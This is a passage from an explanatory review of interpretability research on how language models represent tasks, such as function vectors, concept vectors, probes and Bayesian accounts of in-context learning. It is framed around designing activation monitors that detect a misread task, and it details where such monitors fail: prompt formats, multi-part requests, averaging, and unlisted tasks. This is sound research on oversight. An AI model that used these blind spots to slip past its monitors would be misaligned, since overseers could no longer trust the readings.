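In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues studied prompts that give instructions instead of examples. Todd and colleagues had found the important heads by shuffling the answers in the examples and testing which heads could restore the correct answers. An instruction has no answers to shuffle, so Davidson and colleagues replaced it with text of about the same length and probability that doesn't help with the task. For the antonym instruction "Create an opposing term", the substitutes included text from Wikipedia ("Based in Toledo"), an instruction for a different task ("Provide the plural version") and strings of random-looking tokens. Llama-3.1-405B generated the instructions, and the researchers kept the five that worked best for each task. They then followed the original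 method, using about 50 tasks and the 20 heads with the largest effects.

In the best models, adding an instruction vector to a prompt with no instruction and no examples raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50%. The instructions themselves gave 71 to 85% in the study's four main Llama models, which have 3 or 8 billion parameters, so the vectors reproduce much of the instructions' effect but not all of it. The vectors worked better in models with further training after pretraining. In OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released a version after each training stage, the vectors improved after training on example responses and again after training on preferences, but changed little after the final stage, reinforcement learning.

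The two kinds of vector come from mostly different heads. Instructions and demonstrations shared 7 of their top 20 heads in both Llama-3.2-3B models and only 4 in both Llama-3.1-8B models. Sharing 4 is still far more than chance, since two random sets of 20 from the 8B model's 1,024 heads would share fewer than one on average. Even the shared heads produced more similar outputs for short and long instructions than for instructions and demonstrations, although that difference shrank in later layers.

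Instructions also seem to spread the task more widely through the model. The top 20 heads for demonstrations had 2.2 to 4.8 times the average causal effect of the top 20 for instructions, so a monitor that reads 20 heads probably captures less of the task when the prompt gives instructions than when it gives demonstrations.

If a monitor can read only one set of heads, the instruction heads seem like the better choice. Davidson and colleagues built mixed vectors by selecting heads using one kind of prompt and taking those heads' outputs on the other kind. All the mixed vectors did worse than the matched ones, but those built from instruction heads' outputs on demonstrations generally lost less accuracy than those built from demonstration heads' outputs on instructions.

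Adding both vectors at once usually beat adding either alone, except in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, where the fixed layer used for the test was a poor choice. Part of the gain comes from the stronger intervention, since some models did about as well when Davidson and colleagues added the same vector twice as a control. The control was less successful when they tested vectors on the other kind of prompt, which suggests that it also matters that each vector has information the other lacks.

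Both kinds of vector did worse on the kind of prompt they hadn't come from, and the drop was larger for instruction vectors. Davidson and colleagues warn that this will make it hard to monitor natural prompts, which may mix examples with instructions or disguise the task. Their own prompts were much tidier, with simple tasks and a layout like "Q: Egypt A:" at the end of even the instructed prompts. They also note that failing to find a common representation this way doesn't prove that none exists. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports one candidate, a group of attention heads that different prompting styles share and whose outputs name the task.

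### Question format and language

Researchers usually compare two vectors by their cosine similarity, which ignores their lengths and measures only how far they point the same way. It is the sum of the products of their entries, divided by the product of their lengths:

- (3, 4) and (6, 8) give (18 + 32) / (5 × 10) = 1, so they point in the same direction.
- (3, 4) and (4, −3) give (12 − 12) / (5 × 5) = 0, so they are at right angles, or orthogonal.

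Two random vectors with thousands of entries are almost always close to orthogonal, so a score near 0 means that two vectors are about as similar as random ones.

*Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) found roughly that score for the same task in two formats. The researchers used seven tasks, such as giving antonyms, naming categories and forming plurals, and called each one a concept. Each task appeared as open-ended word pairs in English, as open-ended word pairs in another language, and as multiple-choice questions in English. For antonyms, a multiple-choice demonstration might give "unveil" and four options, with "(d)" as the answer because option d is "conceal". The models were Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 and 72 billion).

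Function vectors for the same concept were nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. Vectors from prompts in the same format were nearly identical even though the prompts covered several concepts, with an average cosine similarity of 0.90 in the largest Llama model. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) had similarly found that open-ended prompts clustered by concept, while multiple-choice prompts for different concepts all clustered together. A monitor that compared a multiple-choice antonym question with stored vectors could therefore match it to a different multiple-choice task.

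The vectors still grouped by format when Opiełka and colleagues had the model answer multiple-choice questions with the word itself instead of a letter, so the letter answers can't be the only cause. Three heads in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model ranked among the top ten for every format, and even their outputs were nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts, so the grouping isn't just a result of different formats using different heads. Within the multiple-choice prompts, though, the same three heads separated the concepts. The task can therefore be read from those prompts, but the vector represents something like "antonym in multiple-choice format" rather than "antonym".

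To find a representation that is more consistent across prompt formats, Opiełka and colleagues instead chose heads whose outputs were similar when prompts shared a concept. For each head, they computed the cosine similarity between its outputs on every pair of the 1,050 prompts. The head's score is the rank correlation between those similarities and a table with 1 for each pair that shares a concept and 0 for each pair that doesn't. A head scores well if its outputs on two antonym prompts are alike even when one is multiple-choice and the other is in French. The sum of the best heads' outputs is a concept vector.

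Concept vectors grouped mainly by concept, though they kept some trace of the format. They also come from mostly different heads than function vectors do. In all four models, the top five heads for each type did not overlap, and the top 20 shared at most four.

One steering example shows the difference. Opiełka and colleagues gave the largest Llama model a prompt that mixed antonym pairs with English-to-French translations and ended with the word "salty". Without steering, the model gave a 49% probability to the start of the French translation and 2% to "sweet". They then added antonym vectors from each of the three formats. The table shows which token gained the most probability.

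| Format the antonym vector came from | With a function vector | With a concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet", up 56 points | "sweet", up 49 points |
| Open-ended, French | "su", up 31 points | "sweet", up 54 points |
| Multiple-choice | an opening bracket, up 53 points | "sweet", up 35 points |

The "su" is probably the start of "sucré", French for "sugary". In the larger models, function vectors from Spanish prompts pushed towards French words almost as strongly as those from French prompts did. The vectors seem to carry a general "foreign language" signal along with the task.

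Ideally, a monitor would read a representation that is stable across prompt formats and that the model uses, but Opiełka and colleagues didn't find one. Concept vectors can strengthen a task that is already in the prompt, but they have almost no effect in a prompt with no demonstrations, so they don't seem able to start a task. Activation patching also failed to identify the attention heads behind them, even when the patched activations came from a different format. A monitor that read concept vectors might detect "antonym" in any format while the model acted on something else.

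Opiełka and colleagues suggest two explanations and leave the choice between them to future work. Concept heads may detect the task while function vector heads carry it out, or the concept heads may just be a backup. If the first is right, a disagreement between the two sets of heads could indicate the third kind of failure, where the model infers the right task but doesn't act on it. If the concept heads are just a backup, a disagreement would be much less informative for a monitor.

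Their patching results also show that even a very low similarity between vectors doesn't rule out a shared task, because near-orthogonal vectors can still transfer a task from one format to another. When they patched a head's average output from multiple-choice prompts into open-ended English prompts with spoiled demonstrations, the most effective head raised the probability of the correct answer by 0.23 on average. In the opposite direction, the best head raised it by only 0.02.

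The way heads communicate also depends on the prompt. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced how three small models complete sentences like "When Ann and Tom met, Tom gave a book to", where the answer is "Ann". The route through the model changed with the order of the names in GPT-2, and with smaller changes of wording in Pythia-160M. When the language of the prompt changed, the models reused many of the same components, but the signals between those components were often specific to the language. Building a monitor therefore requires knowing both which heads matter and what their outputs look like in the kind of prompt being monitored.

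### Different wordings of the same request

Smaller changes of wording do less damage. Nadaf wrote eight prompt templates for each of 12 tasks. Those for antonyms included "The opposite of X is", "antonym(X) =" and "What is the antonym of X?". Nadaf extracted a vector with each template and tested it with the other seven, giving 4,032 pairings across six models. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, antonym accuracy was 0.74 whether the vector was tested with its own template or a different one. With different templates, past-tense accuracy dropped from 0.89 to 0.79, and English-to-Spanish translation had the largest drop, from 0.83 to 0.66. Switching styles, say from a question to something like computer code, reduced accuracy no more than rewording within one style.

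Nadaf concludes that function vectors capture an abstract instruction, independent of style. The two studies varied different things, which may explain why this seems to contradict Opiełka and colleagues. None of Nadaf's styles was multiple-choice, so the model always had to give the answer directly. Every template also contained a word or phrase specific to the task, such as "antonym" or "capital", so the test prompt already gave the model some information about the task. The vector may have needed only to strengthen a task that the model had partly inferred. Testing whether a vector steers the model is also different from testing whether vectors resemble each other, and Nadaf's results show that the two tests can give very different results.

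Once the task is known, the cosine similarity between vectors from two templates adds almost nothing to predictions of how well a vector will transfer, explaining at most 1.1 percentage points more of the variation in accuracy. Many pairs of vectors had a similarity above 0.80 but still gave an accuracy below 0.40. The quality of the vector mattered much more, since a vector that worked well with its own template usually worked well with the others (the correlation was between 0.80 and 0.93, depending on the model).

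### Where in the prompt to look

The token at which the representation is read also matters. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, looked for task representations at different points in prompts made of lines like "Q: true A: false". They mainly used three sizes of Gemma 3, with 4 to 27 billion parameters, and repeated the main experiments on Qwen3. At each layout token (the Q, the A, the two colons and the line break), they trained a linear probe to tell 14 simple tasks apart. They also copied the activation at that token into a prompt with no examples to test whether the model would then do the task.

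After one complete example, the probe identified the task almost perfectly at every layout token. But copying an activation mostly worked only if it came from the colon just before an answer. Activations from the other layout tokens gave close to zero accuracy on most tasks. The transferable form of the task representation emerges just before each answer and fades in between.

A probe can do well on tasks like these by recognising vocabulary, because a prompt full of countries is probably about capitals. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the test on nine list tasks that share a vocabulary, such as choosing the first item or reversing the list, and accuracy remained high. A probe trained only on the other layout tokens could also recognise tasks at the final colon. It was right every time for most tasks and 75 to 81% of the time for the list tasks, where guessing would give 6% at best.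 The model seems to keep a steady signal of the current task and to add something at the final colon that makes it perform the task.

A monitor could read the steady signal before the prompt ends, but that signal is a readable label, of a sort that may play little part in the answer. The last token before the answer is a better place to look for evidence of what the model is about to do. In a chat, that is presumably the last token before the reply, though Li and colleagues tested only the question-and-answer layout.

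A vector taken from a prompt's final colon may cover only the first part of the task. Some of the prompts combined independent tasks. Given "opponent, iDisk", for example, the model had to answer "ally, Apple", the antonym of the first word and the maker of the second. The vector from the colon made the model do the first task but not the second, which appeared later, at the comma between the two answers. When the researchers copied activations from the matching comma in the demonstrations, the next answer was right 20 to 46% of the time, depending on the model, compared with less than 1% for activations from the colon.

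A large-scale study by Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2025), *One Task Vector Is Not Enough*, had already reached a similar conclusion. Li and colleagues say their comma result is consistent with that study, and suggest that a model can delay representing a later subtask until it reaches that subtask, especially if the subtasks are largely unrelated.

If the teacher asks for the names in alphabetical order and then for a short welcome message to the class, a monitor that reads only the end of the request may detect the sorting task but not the message task. A misreading of the second task might not show until the model has written the sorted list. To catch it, the monitor would have to read again whenever the model starts a new subtask while writing.

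Some tasks may not form a usable vector at any single token. On two tasks, counting the colours or fruits in a list, vectors from prompts with 32 examples recovered less than half of the accuracy that the examples gave in all three Gemma models. Li and colleagues suspect that counting requires the model to keep track of intermediate results that one vector doesn't capture. For such tasks, a missing vector is weak evidence that the model has misunderstood.

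### Matching a request to stored vectors

A simple monitor would store a vector for each known task and find the one closest to an incoming request. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) presents a web tool that does this for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2. For each task category, such as summarisation, the tool averages the final-layer activations at the last token of each example instruction. It then ranks the categories by their cosine similarity to the user's prompt.

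For "The capital of France is", the categories "Country Capitals" and "Next Item" score highly, though the second may reflect the unfinished sentence more than the task. ELIA also generates explanations of its rankings and checks them automatically. For this part of the tool, 92 to 100% of the statements passed, depending on the kind of explanation. But the check compares the explanations with the similarity scores and doesn't test whether the top category is the task the model is about to do. The stored vectors are also plain averages, not selected for their effect on the answer.

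Suppose a monitor of this kind builds its vector for sorting by surname from demonstrations, and the teacher's request matches that vector poorly. The model may have inferred the wrong task, or it may have inferred the right one from an instruction, which produces a different vector than demonstrations do. The match could also be poor because sorting is only one part of a longer request. Li and colleagues found that the vector for antonyms alone differed from the vector for antonyms within a larger task, even when both led to the same answers.

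A low score is easier to interpret if the monitor can compare it with scores from prompts in the same format, such as instructions to sort by surname that the model is known to follow correctly. If those also match the stored vector poorly, the format is the likely cause. It would be better to store vectors from instructions for both surname and first-name sorting, and check which is closer to the request's vector. The format then affects both scores about equally. The three shared heads in the Llama model give some reason to expect this to work, since they distinguished tasks within a format even though they didn't match across formats.

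The reference set then has to grow with the number of formats. Judging by these studies, it needs separate entries for instructions and demonstrations, for open-ended and multiple-choice questions, and for each language. It probably doesn't need entries for most rewordings within a format, though Nadaf's evidence for that comes from steering, not matching. Fifty tasks in two languages, with two ways of presenting the task and two question types, would take 400 vectors. None of these studies shows how many formats are enough for ordinary requests, which mix instructions, examples and background in ways that don't fit a template.

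A monitor could also judge a vector by its effect on the model's output instead of its similarity to other vectors. For example, it could extract a task vector from the teacher's request, insert it into bare lists where surname order and first-name order differ, and see which name the model puts first. It would have to swap in other names before extracting the vector, for the same reason that Hendel and colleagues used dummy queries. Format can interfere here too, as the opening bracket in the antonym example shows, but a stray bracket is easy to recognise as a formatting problem, whereas the cause of a low cosine similarity can't be identified from the score.

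## How a model weighs several possible tasks

The teacher's request may match a monitor's stored vectors for surname and first-name sorting about equally well. This could mean that the model gives the two tasks similar weight, but that depends on how a model combines the evidence in a prompt. The most developed account of this process comes from Bayesian statistics.

### Prior odds and evidence

On the Bayesian account, training leaves a model with a starting preference among tasks, and the prompt then shifts it. For two tasks A and B, the calculation is

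odds of A over B = prior odds × [P(example 1 | A) / P(example 1 | B)] × [P(example 2 | A) / P(example 2 | B)] × …

Each ratio measures how much better an example fits task A than task B. Multiplying the ratios assumes the examples are independent once the task is fixed.

Suppose the model's prior odds of surname sorting over first-name sorting are 1 to 9, or a 10% probability of surname sorting. The teacher adds two short lists that are in surname order but not in first-name order. One such list would rule out first-name sorting if people never made mistakes, but they do, so assume each list is only three times as probable under surname sorting as under first-name sorting. After one list the odds are 3 to 9, or 25%. After both they are 9 to 9, or 50%, and a third such list would make them 3 to 1. The calculation is often easier in natural logarithms, which turn the multiplication into addition: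 −2.20 + 1.10 + 1.10 = 0.

Now suppose both lists read "Ann Brown, Ben Lopez, Zoe Young", which is sorted by both first name and surname. The ratio for each list is 1, so the odds stay at 1 to 9, and twenty more such lists wouldn't change them. A person reading this prompt can't tell which order the teacher wants, but the model still gives first-name sorting a probability of 90%, and its activations may show little sign of doubt. Conversely, most people who saw the two surname-sorted lists would be sure that the teacher wanted surnames, but the model in the worked case is at even odds. A detector of the model's uncertainty can therefore miss ambiguous requests and flag clear ones.

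(An example that fits both tasks can still carry some information if people would be more likely to choose it for one of them. "menu → menu" is a correct translation into French and also a correct copy, but ten such pairs would be an odd way to demonstrate translation.)

Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, split a model's expected error into two parts: the gap between the model and the best possible Bayesian predictor, and the uncertainty that even that predictor would have. For a mixture of numerical prediction problems, they proved that uncertainty about the type of problem shrinks exponentially as examples accumulate. The worked case follows the same pattern, since each informative list multiplies the odds by three. But the theorem applies to randomly drawn examples, and the uncertainty does not shrink this way when a user happens to give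 only examples that fit both tasks.

### Adding examples and steering

In Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, the Bayesian account becomes a formula that one can fit to a real model. It gives the log odds that the model adopts a target behaviour rather than its default:

log odds = b + γN^(1−α) + a·m

Here b is the log of the prior odds, N is the number of examples that support the target behaviour, and m is the strength of steering towards it. The constant γ sets how much examples count, and the constant a sets how much steering counts. α reduces the value of later examples, because earlier measurements showed that models gain less from each further example than an ideal Bayesian would. The worked case uses the formula with b = −2.20, γ = 1.10, no discount and no steering.

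The behaviour becomes more likely than not when the log odds pass zero, which happens at

N* = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α)).

If α is 0.5 and the other numbers stay as in the worked case, N* is 2² = 4, so the discount doubles the number of lists needed to reach even odds. Steering that adds 1.10 to the log odds reduces N* to 1.

Three predictions follow from the formula. Added examples should change behaviour slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, because probability is an S-shaped function of log odds. Steering should shift the whole curve, so that the model needs fewer or more examples to reach the same probability. A fixed change in the log odds should change the probability most when the odds are close to even. For example, adding 1.10 to the log odds raises the probability from 50% to 75% if the odds were even, but only from about 1% to 4% if they were 1 to 81.

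Bigelow and colleagues tested this mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using personas that the model doesn't normally adopt, such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist. The prompts contained up to 128 questions about whether the speaker would make a given statement, each followed by the answer that fits the persona. They measured the probability that the model would answer the next question in persona. They also steered the model towards or away from the persona. They fitted the four constants to the model's behaviour at some steering strengths, then used them to predict its behaviour at others.

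The formula's predictions correlated with behaviour at 0.98, averaged over five personas. Correlations were about the same in Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which needed only a few examples to adopt a persona. The correlation for the number of examples at which behaviour switches was 0.97 in the smaller Llama model and in Gemma, and 0.91 in Qwen. The formula also worked on a task without personas, in which the model had to learn scrambled labels for financial news (0.96). It did somewhat worse on traits the model already shows, such as an interest in science (0.87).

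The formula fits poorly under very strong steering, when answers approach 50/50 chance however many examples the prompt contains. In some other models, including Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. The formula also describes averages over many prompts better than single prompts, which is a drawback for a monitor that has to judge one request. And it equates the probability of an answer with the model's belief, so a good fit shows that behaviour changes as a Bayesian's would, but not where in the activations the odds are represented.

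Even so, the formula suggests that one could measure how close a model is to a tie by steering it towards the competing task and recording how strong the steering must be to change the answer. If steering adds a constant to the log odds, that strength is proportional to the original lead. For the teacher's request, a switch from first-name order to surname order after slight steering would suggest a near-tie, while a model with odds of 1 to 81 would need much stronger steering.

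### Doing several tasks at once

In those experiments, every example in a prompt supported the same persona, so personas never competed within a prompt. In *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024) mixed 20 examples each of three or four tasks in a single prompt, in random order. In one set, some examples gave the answer to a sum in digits and others gave it in English, French or Spanish words. The prompt ended with a new sum, such as "91 + 83 →".

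GPT-3.5, Llama-3 70B and Qwen-1.5 72B all spread their probability over the correct answers to more than one task. On the prompt above, Llama-3 gave the four correct answers 52%, 13%, 11% and 22%. Llama-3 tended to favour digits, while Qwen favoured English words. GPT-3.5 favoured no task strongly on sums, but it strongly favoured naming capitals when the prompt also included examples of naming continents and capitalising country names. Since the examples were evenly balanced, these differences may partly reflect different priors.

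They may also reflect ability. Xiong and colleagues suggest thinking of the output as a weighted sum:

P(output | prompt) ≈ Σ P(output | task, prompt) × P(task | prompt), summed over tasks.

A correct answer can therefore have a low probability either because the model assigns the task a low probability or because it performs the task badly. If the model assigns a task a probability of 50% but gets it right 20% of the time, the correct answer gets 10%. In a set of tasks about the letters of a word, all three models assigned almost no probability to the correct answers for the last letter and a lot to outputs that fit none of the tasks. In such a case, we can't read the probability of each task directly from the output.

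Xiong and colleagues also trained a small GPT-2 model to return one character of an eight-character string. Each training prompt demonstrated a single task, such as returning the second character. When the researchers later mixed examples of returning the second character and the sixth character in one prompt, the probabilities the model gave the two answers roughly matched the proportions of the examples.

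If a prompt contains 12 examples of one task and 8 of another, each favouring its own task by 3 to 1, the simple odds calculation starts from even odds and cancels eight examples on each side. The remaining four give the first task odds of 81 to 1, or about 99%. A model that follows the proportions gives it 60% instead, which is sensible if the model treats every line as a fresh draw from a mixture of tasks. The 60% then reflects uncertainty about which task the next line will follow, which nobody could know, rather than about what the prompt contains, since it contains both tasks.

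Xiong and colleagues then looked at the task vectors of Llama-3 8B on mixed prompts. They projected them onto two axes chosen to separate the pure tasks. Prompts with two tasks gave vectors roughly on the line between the two pure vectors, and prompts with equal numbers of all three gave vectors near the middle. To check whether this position matters, the researchers blended two pure vectors,

V = λV₁ + (1 − λ)V₂,

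and inserted the blend into a prompt with no examples. The model gave probability to both answers, and changing λ shifted the balance. But the blend also produced more irrelevant output than real mixed prompts did, and the probabilities followed λ less closely. Blending is enough to make a model do two tasks at once, but a real mixed prompt evidently changes more than the blend does.

The mixture is visible only briefly, because the model tends to settle on one task after the first token of its answer and stay with it. If the teacher's model has written "Adam", the rest of the list will probably follow first names, even if the odds were close. A monitor that looks for a near-tie has to read the activations, or the full set of output probabilities, before the model writes that first token.

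### What each example contributes

A blend between two task vectors could come about because the model adds up contributions from individual examples. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* tests this directly. Its authors worked mainly with Gemma-2-2B and extracted a function vector from each single prompt, where Todd and colleagues had averaged over many. To isolate the contribution of example i, they blocked attention so that the last token could see only that example and the query, and called the result vᵢ. They then asked how well a weighted sum reproduces the vector v from the complete prompt:

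v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ.

They fitted one set of weights for a whole batch of prompts, so the weights couldn't adapt to each prompt. The weighted sum still closely matched the real vector, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925. Injecting the sum into prompts without examples recovered most of the accuracy that the real vector gave.

In ordinary prompts, the heads that build the function vector attend most to recent examples. To see what happens when some examples are uninformative, the researchers built prompts in which about two-thirds of the examples also fit a second task. In a past-tense prompt, for instance, "let → let" could also be an example of copying, while "make → made" clearly shows the past tense. When three of ten examples were clear, those three received 61% of the attention in the intact model and 32% when the researchers prevented examples from exchanging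 information. Further tests showed that this exchange improves the vector mostly by changing which examples the heads attend to, and less consistently by changing what the heads copy from them.

A Bayesian would behave in roughly this way, but would ignore "let → let" entirely because it fits both tasks equally well, whereas the model still gives such pairs more than a third of its attention. More importantly, attention weights are shares of a fixed total, so adding more examples of the same kind mostly divides that total into smaller shares. In the odds calculation, each added example multiplies the odds again. The position of a function vector may therefore reflect the average of the examples better than the amount of evidence they provide. Two surname-sorted lists could give a similar vector to twenty, even though twenty should leave far less doubt about the task.

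The decomposition covers only the heads that build the vector, and the tasks are single-word mappings. Later layers may still let one task alone determine the output after the contributions are added.

### Reading beliefs from activations

Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026), in *Stories in Space*, tracked what a model infers from continuous text rather than from rows of examples. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct short stories and asked after each sentence how happy, sad or frightening the story was so far, on a scale from 0 to 10. They averaged the possible answers, weighted by the model's probability for each, and rescaled the result to 0–1. They asked similar questions about genres and a set of arbitrary concepts.

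The researchers also ran the model on the story without a question and saved the activation at the end of each sentence. They trained linear probes to predict the model's ratings from these activations. On 500 new stories, the typical error was 0.09 for emotions and genres and 0.11 for the arbitrary concepts. So even before anyone mentioned a concept, the activations contained much of the information needed to predict how the model would rate it.

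The probes' raw scores were systematically off, however. A probe is calibrated if its scores match the quantity it predicts, so that cases scored 0.7 have an average rating of 0.7. Bigelow and colleagues corrected the scores with isotonic regression, which stretches or compresses the scale to fit known cases but never reverses the order of two scores. If stories with a raw score of 0.5 had an average rating of 0.3, for example, the correction would change 0.5 to 0.3. The correction removed most of the bias, but it can't fix a probe that ranks stories wrongly, and it needs a set of cases with known true values.

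If a task monitor's raw score is halfway between surname and first-name sorting, the model's odds may not be even. The scale might be distorted enough that they are 80 to 20. Correcting it would require requests for which the model's actual odds are known, perhaps from its output probabilities on tasks it does well. This calibration makes the probe's scores match the model's odds, but doesn't ensure that either matches what the user meant.

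These ratings may also not be beliefs in the Bayesian sense. The questions about emotions and genres ask for a degree, so a rating of 5 out of 10 for happiness can mean that the story is moderately happy, not that its happiness is uncertain. A probe trained on such ratings would learn to predict degree, so a probe meant to measure uncertainty between tasks would have to be trained on the probabilities of the tasks instead.

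The steering results also give reason for caution. Adding a probe's direction at one layer didn't change the ratings, because later layers undid the change. Adding directions across seven layers worked, and so did adding the difference between average activations at a single layer. Steering towards sadness also raised the ratings for anger, and these unintended effects were generally larger between emotions that the model represents similarly. Closely related tasks may overlap in the same way, so a higher score for one could partly reflect the other.

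### When a vector lies between two tasks

The best evidence that a model is unsure when its vector lies between two tasks comes from small models that researchers train themselves. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) trained transformers on sequences from a few hidden sources. In the simplest experiment, each sequence was a series of rolls from one of three biased dice, and the model had to predict the next roll. Because the researchers built the dice, they could calculate the exact probability that each die was the source after any number of rolls.

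They then described the model's hidden state as a mixture of three task vectors, one for each die, with weights that sum to 1. These weights closely followed the exact probabilities as the rolls accumulated. The same was true for Markov chains, in which each token depends on the one before, and for linear equations. Changing the weights also changed the predictions as expected. When they replaced the mixture with a random one, the mismatch between the model's output and what that mixture should predict fell from 0.11 to 0.03 for dice and from 0.23 to 0.06 for Markov chains, where 0 is a perfect match.

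In these models, then, a position between two task vectors means uncertainty. But every sequence came from a single source, so uncertainty was the only possible reason for a mixture. Yan and colleagues gave a language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, statements by one of three personas and fitted the hidden state in the same way. The weight on the right persona rose from one third with no statements to 0.95 with 128. This evidence is weaker because nobody can calculate the exact probabilities for the language model, and the researchers didn't intervene on the persona weights.

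In other cases, averaging can put a vector between two tasks even when the model isn't uncertain. This happens with Xiong and colleagues' mixed prompts. It is what one would expect if, as Dong and colleagues conjecture, a task vector is a weighted sum of the demonstrations. Researchers can also cause it by averaging vectors across a batch of prompts. If a model reads half the prompts as requests to sort by surname and the other half as requests to sort by first name, the average vector lies between the two tasks even if the model was certain every time. A monitor should therefore measure uncertainty on single prompts.

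One could try to distinguish averaging from uncertainty by adding another informative example. If a prompt has ten examples of each task and the model is at 50%, another example that favours surnames by 3 to 1 raises their probability to 75% under the odds calculation, but only to 11 out of 21, or 52%, under averaging. The difference will be smaller in practice because later examples count for less, as the discount in the log-odds formula implies. It also shrinks in short prompts. With one example of each task, a further example gives 75% under the odds calculation and 67% under averaging, which would be hard to tell apart.

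The weights could also be noise, because a method that fits weights for two tasks returns weights for any activation, even one that has little to do with either task. Repeating the measurement with different names in the teacher's list would help distinguish noise from a tie. Weights that stay near one half are better evidence of a tie than weights that swing between 0.2 and 0.8 and average one half.

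A good probe fit doesn't fully remove this worry. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six small open models long strings of letters from processes that move between hidden states. They trained linear probes to recover each hidden state's probability given the letters so far. At the best layer, the probes explained 83 to 99% of the variation, and inserting a different set of probabilities shifted the model's predictions to match. These models evidently track graded uncertainty, though about the state of a process and only after thousands of letters. But in three of the four families of process, probes did surprisingly well even on control strings without the long-range structure. In one family, the probabilities of the hidden states and of the next letters carried the same information, so no linear probe could show which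 the model represents.

The hardest case is a third task that isn't on the monitor's list. Suppose the vectors for surname and first-name sorting are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). A request with the vector (0.5, 0.5, 0) is an even mixture of the two. One with the vector (0.5, 0.5, 3) gets the same weights, but most of it points in a direction that neither task uses. The two tasks account for only 0.5 of its squared length of 9.5, or about 5%. A monitor that reports only the weights would describe both requests as a tie. The persona experiment has a similar weakness at its starting point, because a model using none of the three personas could get weights of one third each, the same as a model using an equal mixture of them.

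Yan and colleagues' results suggest that the unexplained part is worth checking. They gave 12 language models unfamiliar variants of simple word tasks, and in all but Gemma-3-4B, the hidden states were nearly orthogonal to the space spanned by the familiar tasks. In their small models, deleting that space ruined performance on the main training tasks but did little harm on new ones, which depended on a separate set of directions. That separation developed only in models trained on many tasks; in the others, new tasks still fell partly within the space of the old ones, where a monitor could mistake them for a mixture of old tasks.

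Even when the unexplained part is small, the model may be representing a third task that combines the other two. For example, if a model is about to give the teacher both lists, one by surname and one by first name, its vector might be halfway between the two sorting tasks even though they aren't competing. Inserting the vector into another prompt could help distinguish this case from a tie, provided that the monitor reads the whole output. A vector for "give both orders" should produce two lists, while a tie should usually produce one.

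## Internal signs that a model has taken up the wrong task

A task vector is hard to interpret without stored vectors to compare it with. Some attention heads are easier to interpret because their outputs translate into words for the task, such as "cities" when a model is about to give a capital. When a prompt misleads the model, heads associated with the intended task tend to weaken, and those associated with a competing task tend to strengthen. This is some of the most direct evidence that inferring the wrong task leaves an internal sign. But it comes from comparing groups of prompts, and a monitor has to judge one request at a time.

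### Earlier work on task recognition

Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling In-Context Learning*, tested whether a model had recognised a task by looking for the task's name in its hidden states. In a prompt that pairs France with Paris and Germany with Berlin, they took the hidden state at "Berlin" in each layer and multiplied it by the matrix that the model normally uses to turn its final layer into scores for the next token. This technique, called the logit lens, ranks the whole vocabulary at every layer. They then noted where the word "capital" came in the ranking:

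peak inverse rank = the largest value of 1 / (rank of the task word) across all layers.

The score is 1 if "capital" ranks first in any layer, and 0.02 if its best rank is 50th. On this prompt, the score reached 1 at layer 17. When the researchers replaced Paris and Berlin with "bar" and "foo", the score fell to 0.

Zhao and colleagues studied eight models with up to 40 billion parameters. The models recognised sentiment analysis, capitals and the colours of objects. They did not recognise classifying questions by type or messages by emotion, even when all the demonstrations were correct. On these unrecognised tasks, they tended to repeat the first example's label or copy the label of an example that resembled the query. A low recognition score is hard to interpret, though, because "question type" is harder to capture in one word than "capital".

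*Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning* (Tao, Chen and Liu, 2024) separates two later stages: working out the answer and putting it into the words the prompt calls for. In one experiment, Gemma-7B judged whether one sentence follows from another. Some prompts labelled the answers "true" and "false", and others "cat" and "dog". The researchers copied the last token's activation from a run that was going to answer "true" into a run that was going to answer "dog".

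When they did this in the early layers, the second run still answered "dog". In the late layers, it answered "true". But in layers 18 to 20, it usually answered "cat", which is the first run's answer in the second run's vocabulary. This happened at least 70% of the time with nearly every set of labels. A model can therefore work out the right answer but express it wrongly, so a wrong output doesn't necessarily mean the model inferred the wrong task.

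*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) later found that the attention heads that matter for recognising a task attend more to the answers in the demonstrations, while those that matter for working out the right answer attend more to the query.

### Heads whose outputs name the task

In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Zhuonan Yang, Jacob Xiaochen Li and colleagues applied the logit lens to individual attention heads. They found what they call lexical task heads as follows:

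1. Write a list of words that describe the task. The list for naming a country's capital includes "city" and "capital", and the list for naming a product's maker includes "company", "firm" and "manufacturers".
2. Run the model on a prompt and translate each head's output at the last token into vocabulary.
3. Check the top ten words. If at least one is on the list, the head counts as a lexical task head for that prompt.
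4. Repeat this over many prompts in the same style. A head counts for the whole style if it passes on at least 10% of them.

The study covered 13 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, and 17 simple tasks such as giving antonyms, forming plurals and translating words. The main results are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

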